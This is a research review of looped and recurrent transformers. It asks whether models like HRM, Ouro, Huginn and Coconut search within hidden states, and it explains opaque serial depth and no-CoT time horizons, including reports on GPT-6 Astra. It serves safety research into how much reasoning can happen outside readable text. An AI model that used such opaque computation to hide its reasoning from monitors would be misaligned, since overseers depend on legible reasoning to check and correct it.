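Looped language models have far more serial depth than the Sokoban agent, which applies nine layers per move. But much of Ouro's depth comes from its distinct layers, and it runs only four loops, one more than the agent's three ticks.

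Looped transformers also share weights as the agent does, by repeating a short stack of distinct layers. The experiments on nested arithmetic suggest that sharing weights makes a repeatable step easier to learn, which is an assumption of the transfer argument.

Looped language models are much less able than the maze networks to handle harder inputs by running longer. They gain little or nothing from more loops than they were trained with. A larger maze needs more repetitions of the same step, but most tokens in a text probably don't. The language models are more like the Sokoban agent, whose gains from extra thinking steps also ran out quickly.

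The biggest difference is that the Sokoban agent keeps its hidden state between moves, so it resumes its unfinished plan at each one, while Huginn normally starts each token's hidden state from fresh noise and Ouro starts it from the token itself. Huginn and Ouro can access what they computed for earlier tokens only through the key-value cache, with the usual limit that no loop can use the results of a later loop.

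Two methods for saving memory or time loosen this restriction. When Ouro generates text, it can keep only the fourth loop's keys and values for earlier tokens and use them in all four loops. The first loop at a new token can then use what the last loop computed for earlier tokens, so serial depth can grow with the length of the text. Ouro's GSM8K score barely changed with this method, from 78.9% to 78.8%, but fell to 18.7% when the model kept only the first loop's keys and values. Geiping and colleagues also let Huginn start each token from the final state of the previous one, which saved one or two loops per token. Neither model was trained this way, so both can evidently work with a state that carries over, but nobody has trained them to keep an unfinished plan in it.

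## Do looped transformers search in their hidden states?

Extra loops raise a language model's scores on some reasoning tests, but we can't learn from the scores alone what the loops compute. Puzzles are easier to study because experimenters know the right answer for every square and can check the network's answer after each loop. Two small looped transformers solve mazes and Sudoku, so they are the closest transformer counterparts to the recurrent puzzle solvers.

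### Two small puzzle solvers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters. It reads a whole puzzle and outputs every square of the answer at once, so it writes no text. It consists of two four-layer transformers, each with its own state. The low-level state $z_L$ changes twice for every change in the high-level state $z_H$:

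$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \;\text{ (twice)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L),$$

where $x$ is the puzzle. HRM goes through this cycle twice per round and runs 16 rounds, each starting from the state where the last one ended. That makes 24 layers per round and 384 in all. Training scores the answer after every round.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network that keeps a proposed answer $y$ and a scratch state $z$. In each round, the network repeats a cycle three times, updating $z$ six times and then $y$ once. Over 16 rounds, it applies 672 layers to a Sudoku.

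The Sudoku benchmark has 1,000 very hard training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. The maze benchmark has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, all on 30×30 grids whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps. An answer with even one wrong square counts as a failure.

| Puzzles solved | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that answers directly | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
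| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (mazes) | 87.4% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues write that HRM excels at tasks that demand extensive search and backtracking. Ordinary Sudoku programs search this way, trying a digit and taking it back if it leads to a contradiction. But a network can solve a puzzle by a different method, as the maze networks did by filling dead ends.

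### How much does the recurrence contribute?

The first row of the table combines the effects of depth, weight sharing and training method, so the table's case for recurrence is weaker than it looks. Other experiments partly separate these effects.

Jolicoeur-Martineau varied TRM's depth on Sudoku. It solved 63.2% of puzzles with 7 layers per round, 81.9% with 20, and 87.4% with 42, but slightly fewer with 72 and 84. A version with four distinct layers and half as many repeats solved only 79.5%, so repeating fewer layers more often worked better at similar depth. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects this is because larger networks overfit on so few training puzzles. If so, the advantage is weak evidence about language models, which train on trillions of tokens.

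ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested HRM on puzzles that require working out the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. When the researchers replaced the two modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size but kept the rounds, the score fell by at most about 5 points. The number of rounds mattered far more. Using two rounds instead of one added 13 points, and using eight doubled the score. But most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but run for only one beat a model trained with one by more than 15 points, and running further rounds added less than that. Training with the loop may therefore improve what the network can do in a single step, much as the refinement loop in attractor models became nearly unnecessary by the end of training.

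The rounds seem to matter more for Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that three looped models kept correcting squares over 16 steps, while a transformer that ran once left more than 30 squares wrong. One of the looped models had a single state and solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. Rodrigues and Kang roughly matched the models' parameter counts, but not their depth. According to Wang and colleagues, adding layers to an ordinary transformer also helps on Sudoku, but even very deep ones do much worse than HRM.

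The order of the layers hardly matters. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes a network that applies its two layers in random order and solves 87.2% of the Sudoku puzzles, with the same number of layer applications as TRM. On mazes, a version trained with 16 applications improved when run with 24, scoring higher than TRM with attention. Each layer must be useful at almost any point in the computation, which rules out a fixed schedule such as "list the candidates, then score them, then choose".

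### Settling on one answer

Attractor models loop until their state reaches a *fixed point*, where another loop barely changes it. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 leads towards 2 from any starting number. Starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, and starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3. If a network behaves like this, its first loop produces a rough answer, and every later loop refines that answer without considering a second candidate.

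HRM's path to an answer is less smooth. Ren and Liu (2026) tracked its error on individual Sudoku puzzles in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls steadily from round to round. On a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many rounds, and then either falls abruptly to zero or never reaches it. During the level stretch, the hidden state often stays near a fixed point that represents a wrong solution. It sometimes jumps from there to the right solution, but sometimes it never leaves.

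Ren and Liu suggest that these wrong fixed points are states where the grid breaks few rules. They counted how often a digit appeared too many times in a row, column or box. In one puzzle that they mapped in detail, this count rose slightly on the way from the wrong solution to the right one before falling to zero. A network that only reduced conflicts would get stuck at the wrong solution. They add that it is too early to conclude that HRM minimizes this count.

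HRM can also reach a correct answer and then move away from it. On puzzles with only one row or one square blank, it kept the solution about 75% of the time, and it failed some puzzles with a single blank square. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this.

A run that visits a wrong solution and then a right one resembles search in that it produces two candidates, but nobody has shown that HRM predicts how good each would be or uses such a prediction to choose between them. Ren and Liu call the process guessing, because the network keeps the first fixed point it reaches. They raised its Sudoku score from 55.0% to 96.9% partly by improving the training data. They also ran HRM on versions of each puzzle with relabeled digits, used ten saved copies of the network, and took a vote among the runs in which the network had signaled a stop. This larger system generates, filters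 and selects candidates, but the program around the network does the selecting.

On mazes, HRM mostly settles early. Rodrigues and Kang found that its solutions largely stop changing after the first round, and *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) describes the same contrast between mazes and Sudoku in both HRM and TRM. The first round has only 24 layers. If each layer extended a path by one step from both ends, the network could cover 48 steps, less than half the length of these paths. It must therefore work in larger jumps or on many parts of the maze in parallel. Further rounds rarely rescue a wrong maze answer, while wrong Sudoku answers often keep changing, as *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports. (Some of the "wrong" maze answers are valid, because a maze can have several shortest paths and the test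 accepts only one of them.)

However, a network whose hidden state settles may still be searching. For example, one rule for finding shortest paths compares every possible midpoint in each round and keeps the shortest combination. Once it has found all the shortest paths, another round changes nothing, so it has reached a fixed point. To tell whether a network is searching, researchers therefore have to look at what the state contains before it settles.

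### Readable facts that the network may not use

Rodrigues and Kang studied HRM with methods similar to those used on the Sokoban agent. Linear probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku square broke a rule, and with up to 96% accuracy whether a maze answer was a valid path. Removing each probe's direction from the state changed the answers no more than removing a random direction did.

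Larger edits did change the answers. Replacing the high-level state with one from another Sudoku shifted the output toward the other puzzle's digits. In mazes, replacing the low-level state from the fourth step onward cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. So these states contain the solution, but the probes did not isolate the part of it that the network uses.

They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4, so the computation seems to be spread widely over the state.

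By contrast, adding a probe's vector in the Sokoban agent could send the agent down another route. But a network can store the same fact in several directions, so removing one may have no effect even if the network relies on the fact. Adding a strong signal for a different plan is a better test of whether the network would follow that plan. Also, most of the probes tested for the current answer and its errors, and none tested whether the state held a second answer, so the study doesn't settle whether HRM compares several answers.

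### What one loop computes

The work of a single loop is easier to identify when each step of a task has one known result. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a ring of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by a starting node and a number of hops, and the model must name the node that many hops away. If the list includes 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from 3 lead to 9.

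The models compared all apply 32 layers. With the same training settings, a model that loops a block of four layers eight times learned the task in all five runs, while a model with 32 distinct layers never did. The model with distinct layers succeeded in four of five runs at a lower learning rate, so it could learn the task, but with more difficulty. On a ring of 32 nodes, which takes more hops to solve, the looped model mastered six hops in one run of three, while the model with distinct layers never got past one hop.

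Probes could read the intermediate nodes from the looped models' activations, usually in the right order. For an eight-hop problem, the number of hops per loop depended on how many loops the model had:

| Layers in block | Loops | Progress along the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop in most runs, finished by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | Roughly one hop per loop, though the first took about two loops |
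| 8 | 4 | Several hops in some loops, finished in loop 4 |

Training fits the steps of the task into however many loops are available, so a loop is not a natural unit of reasoning. Loops beyond those needed added no hops. The researchers did not test whether a model could make more hops when run with more loops than it had trained with.

They also checked whether the models use these intermediate results. Partway through the loops, they replaced the state at the answer position with one from a prompt that had the same ring but a different start. The model then finished the walk from that other start and gave the answer for it. In two of three runs, this happened every time as long as the swap came after the second loop. In the third run, the swap had to come after the sixth.

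This is good evidence of an algorithm that advances from loop to loop, but the algorithm isn't search, because each node has only one outgoing connection and there are no alternatives to choose between. Even where a choice of direction existed, one of the models examined took the longer route. On a ring of 16 nodes, it made twelve hops forward when four hops backward would have reached the same node.

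When the model with 32 distinct layers did learn, its intermediate nodes all became readable late, between layers 26 and 30. When the researchers also trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the answer, the steps spread out much as in the looped model. Distinct layers can therefore learn a gradual method too, but looping made training more likely to produce one.

### Steps that the output layer cannot read

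*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) also studies looped transformers that follow chains, in this case through a network of facts with several kinds of relation. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) retrained a published model for this kind of task. The model has 30 million parameters, loops a block of four layers, and learns 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities. Answering a ten-hop question requires following ten relations in sequence.

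Lam-Muir applied the model's output layer after every loop to find when the correct answer first ranked highest. This typically happened at loop 1 for one-hop questions and at loop 4 for ten-hop questions. The model therefore needs more loops for longer chains but covers several hops in each. The correct answer's lead over the alternatives jumps within a single loop. Further loops don't extend the chain, and the answer almost always stays in first place. The state continues to grow in size, but the output layer rescales its input, so this growth doesn't affect the ranking.

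The output layer never ranked the intermediate entities highly enough to count as readable. This could mean that the model skips them, or that it stores them in a form that the output layer doesn't read. Sesodia and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about concluding that the model skips them. In their models, the output layer followed every hop in only one run for each number of loops, while probes could read the hops in most runs.

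The same problem affects the evidence on Huginn. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded its states with the output layer and with the coda, but trained no probes. Sesodia and colleagues summarize the result as little evidence that Huginn takes one step of reasoning per loop. The number of loops also varied during Huginn's training, which may discourage a fixed division of work between them.

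*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), which Sesodia and colleagues also cite, found that trained looped models settle into *cyclic* fixed points. Each layer in the block reaches its own stable state, and the model moves through the same series of states in every loop. The series resembles the stages an ordinary transformer goes through once. This looks more like repeating a whole forward pass to improve its result than like taking a new step in a search. Still, earlier loops could have compared options before the model settled into the cycle.

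On problems of known depth, as in its other tests, Ouro gains nothing from running more loops than it used in training. *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger Ouro model on evaluating logical circuits, with four solved examples in the prompt. The model scored 53.0% with one loop, 64.2% with the four used in training and 58.3% with 32, where guessing would score 50%. Huginn scored too low on all three of the paper's tasks to be included in the comparison. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for a looped model that writes code, whose average score peaked at three loops and was lower at four, six and eight.

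### Several branches in one vector

The boldest claim about search in hidden states concerns Coconut, a slightly different design that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Coconut replaces some written reasoning with *continuous thoughts*. The model uses its final hidden state at one position directly as the input at the next, without first choosing a word. This is recurrence over time, which the Sokoban agent also has but Huginn and Ouro normally lack.

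A written token commits the model to one step, while a vector can mix several. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) develops this into a theory of parallel search. Suppose each vertex of a graph has its own direction in the hidden state, which we write as $v_A$ for vertex A. If S leads to A and B, A leads to C, and B leads to D and E, the thoughts could be

$$h_0 = v_S, \qquad h_1 = v_A + v_B, \qquad h_2 = v_C + v_D + v_E.$$

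Each thought moves every branch forward by one edge. The model never has to backtrack, and it can test whether E is reachable by checking for $v_E$. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites this work for the result that the number of continuous thoughts needed grows linearly with the size of the graph, while the number of written tokens needed would grow quadratically.

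The superposed state meets only the first requirement of the strict definition, by supplying several candidates. The sum $h_2$ indicates that E is reachable but doesn't record that the path goes through B. To choose its first move, the model would have to trace the path back through the earlier thoughts, or store each branch's origin along with its end. If several routes reach the goal, it would also need a way to judge which is better. Without these additions, the method determines whether the goal is reachable but doesn't select a plan.

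Whether trained models do this is a further question. A hidden state that seems to contain both A and B might only reflect uncertainty about which to write next, as in any language model that gives two words similar probabilities. To search in parallel, the model must also compute what follows from each branch. An experimenter could test this by removing $v_B$ from the first thought and letting the model recompute the second. If the branches are separate, D and E should disappear and C should remain. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this kind of intervention for Coconut and a related model, replacing one thought and carrying the change through all the later ones.

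Fan and colleagues provide some evidence that a looped model represents alternative solution steps. Their system, LOTUS, inserts blank positions between the question and the answer and refines them all together over several loops. Training pushes each position toward the matching word of a written solution. When the researchers applied the output layer to the finished positions, they recovered most of the solution's steps and also found noticeable probability on other valid steps that had not appeared in training. With three billion parameters, LOTUS scored within a point of written reasoning on grade-school math problems.

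These alternatives are readable because training aligned the positions with words, so the result doesn't apply to models such as Huginn that are trained only on the final prediction. Probability on a second valid step also doesn't mean that the model worked out where that step would lead. Fan and colleagues point out that earlier Coconut-type methods perform worse than written reasoning in models above a billion parameters, and that the gap widens with size. If continuous thoughts gave these models an effective parallel search, one might expect the opposite, although math word problems rarely require exploring many branches.

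### Running the Sokoban experiments on a looped language model

The Sokoban researchers read a plan from the hidden state, followed it from tick to tick, and changed it. A similar experiment on a looped language model could use short route-finding problems. The prompt would name a start and a goal, then list one-way roads and their lengths, with two routes to the goal. The goal would come before the roads so that the model could take it into account while processing the road tokens. The model would then have to name the next stop without writing any reasoning first.

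Ouro's scores suggest that the model would first need further training on such problems, since a probe can't find a good plan if the model doesn't form one. The researchers would then let the model write out its whole route and train probes to predict, for each road, whether the route will include it. They would apply the probes after every loop, both at the roads' tokens and at the last token of the prompt.

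Since every loop uses the same weights, a probe trained on the state after loop 2 may also work after loop 4. If it does, the model probably stores its plan in the same form throughout, and researchers can use the same probe to watch the plan improve from loop to loop. Ouro has only four loops to probe, while Huginn has 32.

Accurate probes alone would not show that a looped transformer searches. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that decoding a future word doesn't show planning. The representation must cause the model to produce both that word and the earlier words that lead up to it. In the road problem, an edit that favors the longer route should therefore change the next stop as well as the later ones. Random vectors of the same size would serve as a control.

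The edits would have to be gentle. Viakhirev and colleagues found that skipping one rescaling step between loops reduced the larger Ouro model's accuracy on circuits to zero by the fourth loop, and the model no longer gave answers in the right format. An edit that only makes the model fail may have damaged the computation in general.

All this could establish a plan that improves from loop to loop. Showing search would take further experiments:

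- At some loop before the model chooses, probes should find both routes at once.
- Something in the state should track each route's total length. Editing that value should reverse the choice while both routes stay readable.
- If the researchers erase the leading route near the last loop, the other should take over. A model that had been refining a single answer would have no replacement ready and too few loops left to build one.

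Earlier studies have done parts of this. Sesodia and colleagues swapped intermediate states on a task with no choices. Rodrigues and Kang combined probes with edits on mazes, but their model doesn't produce text, and they didn't look for a second route.

Another experiment could test whether these models rely on an earlier plan, as the Sokoban agent does. After the model names the first stop, the researchers could erase whatever the key-value cache holds about the planned route and leave the description of the roads intact. If the rest of the model's route gets worse, it was relying on the earlier plan; if not, it plans afresh at every token.

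## How much serial computation do frontier models do between written tokens?

How far a language model could search within one forward pass depends partly on how many sequential steps it can take before writing a token. For a small research model, anyone can count the layers. For frontier models, the most capable ones, companies often keep this number secret, and in some new designs it isn't clear what counts as a layer. Researchers have therefore tried calculating a limit from a model's design and testing what the model can solve without writing any reasoning first.

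### Counting operations instead of layers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a readable intermediate step. In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as readable, so the chain can't be longer than one forward pass.

To put a number on it, they break the model down into very simple operations. Each one either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. Operations that can happen at the same time add nothing to each other's depth. Adding up $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, since a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

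| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply the activation function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, two rounds of adding, apply the activation function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, two rounds of adding | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The same method gives upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Here $T$ is the length of the text in tokens:

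| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters. For the largest model, going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds only 140 operations to 11,522.

These numbers look large because each layer contains many small operations in sequence. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so its 4,490 operations come to about 170 per layer. If each layer carries out one step of a search, as in the model that climbed trees one edge at a time, those operations are enough for about 26 steps.

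Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand, which can take hours for each design. They also released a program that takes seconds, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some ways to combine operations.

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, is the clearest case. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block for up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token at a time. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position that mixes the tokens predicted to be likely there.

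Anyone can read the tokens, but not the vectors. If the vectors count as unreadable, the longest opaque chain runs through all 48 steps. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, put the bound in that case at 608,016, compared with 21,235 for the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. That is 28.6 times as much. If the vectors count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times as much. (The higher figure is also a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.)

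Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. They limited each vector to the model's eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%, and performance on mathematics, coding and science tests stayed the same. With the 3% limit, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final word for that position or a nearby position.

The higher figure also matters for a question about search, because DiffusionGemma performs the same long sequence of operations whether or not people can read the intermediate states. A low opaque depth therefore limits how much a model can compute between readable states, but not how much it can compute in total.

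Sheffield, Westover and colleagues tried to make the judgment about readability less subjective in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They count an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or retrained the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data. Ordinary later training doesn't change the classification, even if it makes the text harder to follow. Developers can therefore calculate opaque serial depth before they train a model.

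They also allow larger basic operations. Any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one counts as a single step, so a circuit can often multiply, add and apply an activation function all at once. By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of the earlier figure. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and text length $S$, the depth is roughly

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right).$$

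Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only four operations per layer. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives a depth of $100 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 8{,}600$ operations.

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep splitting it between model size and data as they have so far, depth would double only every three to four years.

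### Available depth and used depth

All these figures are upper bounds, and a model may use far less depth than its bound allows. This is partly because each bound comes from the shallowest known circuit that does the same job as the network. A shallower circuit could lower the bound, but finding the shallowest one is infeasible for a large network.

Some operations also contribute nothing to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, runs a procedure twice in each of its 61 layers to repeatedly rescale a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 operations to the longest path, for a total of $61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$. These operations use no learned parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high total as a flaw in their measure. Without them, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

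Most importantly, a model may not learn to use the depth it has. Eight-layer transformers failed to learn searches their layers could have carried out, and extra loops made Ouro worse at mathematics. Two models of equal depth can therefore differ greatly in how many dependent steps they complete, and only tests of what they do can show the difference.

### What models solve without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), again with Redwood Research, reports the broadest test of this kind. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and several other areas. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

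The researchers then estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs. They had measured human times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time and found where it crossed 50%. As a second measure of a question's difficulty, they used the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, used in any successful attempt out of eight.

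| | Horizon in human time | Horizon in o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 3 minutes | About 1,500 |
| Time to double | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for doubling | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |

For comparison, an earlier study of software tasks found that horizons doubled about every 182 days when models could write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a forward pass.

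The three-minute horizon doesn't measure serial depth, because a network can do in parallel much of what a person does one step at a time, such as working out the digits when multiplying two large numbers. Likewise, 1,500 tokens from o3-mini don't mean 1,500 dependent steps, since much of a chain of thought is explanation and checking. Some of the benchmarks also test factual recall, which takes a person time but needs little reasoning. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low, because models trained to reason in text may do badly when they have to answer at once. The horizon is still fairly good evidence that models are getting better at answering without writing out their reasoning.

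### Written text as an outer loop

Most reasoning models can write much more than an answer, and each token they write starts another pass through the same layers. If a model with 80 layers writes 1,000 tokens, its computation can run through 80,000 layers in sequence, provided each token contains the information the next step needs.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters that this computation happens in sequence by comparing one long chain of thought with many short ones. The model reads a list of edges that form two separate, identical graphs. It also receives a start node and two possible targets, one in each graph, and has to name the target connected to the start.

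A transformer can solve these graph problems by writing one chain of polynomial length, as it can any problem in P. But suppose it instead writes polynomially many chains of constant length and takes a majority vote. If TC0 does not contain the class L, its accuracy on the hardest problems then falls toward 50%, the same as guessing, as the graphs grow. The chains run in parallel and counting the votes takes constant depth, so the whole procedure is still equivalent to a constant-depth circuit.

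For the experiments, they designed graphs with a series of junctions. Two routes, one of three edges and one of five, connect each junction to the next, and a third path leads to a dead end. They trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of chain: the shortest route, some route without its wrong turns, or a complete depth-first search with every vertex in the order of its first visit. On the largest graphs, which had five such stages, the share of chains that correctly connected the start to a target was:

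| Chains used in training | Correct chains |
|---|---|
| Shortest route | 0.0% |
| Some route | 11.2% |
| Complete search | 100% |

The first model's results matched those of a random walker. A walker has three ways to go at the first junction and four at each later one, because the unused route from the previous junction also ends there. With $d$ stages, the chance of always picking the shortest route is

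$$\frac{1}{3 \cdot 4^{\,d-1}},$$

or one in 768 for $d = 5$. The model evidently couldn't look far enough ahead to tell a dead end from the right road, though both were only a few edges long. It would need hundreds of attempts to do what the third model did in one longer chain.

Mirtaheri and colleagues saw the same pattern in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, the models did no better than guessing. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to beat guessing, and many of those tokens only described the approach. Voting over several chains helped only once the chains were long enough.

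The researchers then took a small model trained on routes without wrong turns and trained it further on its own successful chains. On graphs with three stages, the share of correct chains rose from 21.2% to 92.0% in four rounds, and the chains became longer. The successful chains included backtracking, which was absent from the original training data. Rewarding success was enough to produce something like a search, as it may have been in the Sokoban agent, but here the model wrote out the search.

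### How text differs from a hidden state

The Sokoban agent carries its whole hidden state from one tick to the next without turning it into words. That state holds 96 numbers for every square of the board, more than 6,000 in all. By comparison, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries holds about 17 bits. Within one tick, the agent can extend routes for several boxes in different parts of the board, whereas a model that writes out its search has to name one vertex at a time.

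One advantage of text is that a language model can look back at everything it has written and avoid a branch it has already rejected. The agent overwrites its state, so when it erases a dead end, it may lose the record that it tried that route. The language model also has a key-value cache, which holds far more information than the tokens, though each layer can use only what lower layers computed earlier.

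The two loops are also trained differently. When researchers train a recurrent agent, they can trace an error back through the hidden state and adjust how earlier steps wrote to it. In a language model, each pass ends with the choice of a token, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that training does not send corrections back through that choice. Reinforcement learning can make useful tokens more likely, but it can't adjust a token slightly, as it could a vector.

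Some experimental designs remove this bottleneck. Coconut's continuous thoughts skip the choice of a word, so a chain of 1,000 would have 1,000 times the opaque depth of one pass. The *full-bandwidth transformer* combines the two loops by writing a token at each step and passing the hidden state along with it. Raschka, who wrote a book on building reasoning models, describes an experiment in which this design shortened a billion-parameter model's written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

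### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. Until then, it seemed reasonable to assume that frontier models applied each layer once per token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, wrote that the method applied to part of the model's architecture. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

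OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This doesn't confirm that Astra loops, because it would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, as Raschka notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training in general terms, without giving the number of layers or loops. Raschka still considers looping very likely, given the reporting and the good results researchers have had with the technique.

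If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra doesn't run dozens of loops over a deep stack. Astra could still be a substantial change for OpenAI. Sheffield and colleagues think the company's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as them.

Raschka doubts that looping explains much of Astra's success, and credits better training methods and data instead. Looping adds computation between tokens, but so does making a model larger. Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but Sol has a similar advantage over its smaller sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses 80% more tokens for about the same performance. In a comparison that Raschka cites, looped models needed about 7% to 18% less training computation than ordinary ones to reach the same prediction error, a useful reduction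 but too small to explain a large improvement in ability.

This is a good argument about Astra's performance in general, but it is less convincing for problems that Astra has to solve without writing, where its lead over earlier models is much larger.

### Astra without a chain of thought

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the tasks from Ward and colleagues and estimates Astra's time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. This range is rough because Astra came close to the top score on the existing tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. The earlier trend implied a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. Astra was clearly better at tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as looking up one item to find the next.

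Subramani tested this more directly with 24 new prompts, most of them questions that require chaining several facts. Both Astra and Sol had to answer at once, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 answers from each model. In one series, each question adds a step to the one before. The simplest asks for the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, then the number of letters in the surname, then the chemical element with that atomic number. Harder versions don't mention Belgrade and make the model work it out:

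| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, while Sol manages two or three. With 20 to 50 answers per question, small differences such as 70% against 62% could be due to chance, but the gap between the models is clear. The questions were new, so Astra can't have memorized the answers, though it could have skipped a step in some cases.

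Subramani suggests that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 could do so much better because looping helps in a way that depth alone does not. A transformer stores different facts in different layers. If layer 40 identifies a river as the Danube, but the capitals on the Danube are stored in layers 20 to 30, an ordinary model can't go back to those layers. A looped model reaches them again in the next loop. An ordinary model could store the same fact in several places, but that would take up parameters. Weight sharing could therefore plausibly matter separately from serial depth. But Astra and Sol differ in many other ways, and nobody outside OpenAI can turn off Astra's loops, if it has them, to see whether the advantage disappears.

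LatentMathBench tests longer chains that need no knowledge of the world. A program generates random sequences of arithmetic operations on a few variables. Each step changes one variable using the current values, and the model must give a final value without writing anything else. Astra handled about four times as many steps as Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as many as GPT-4.

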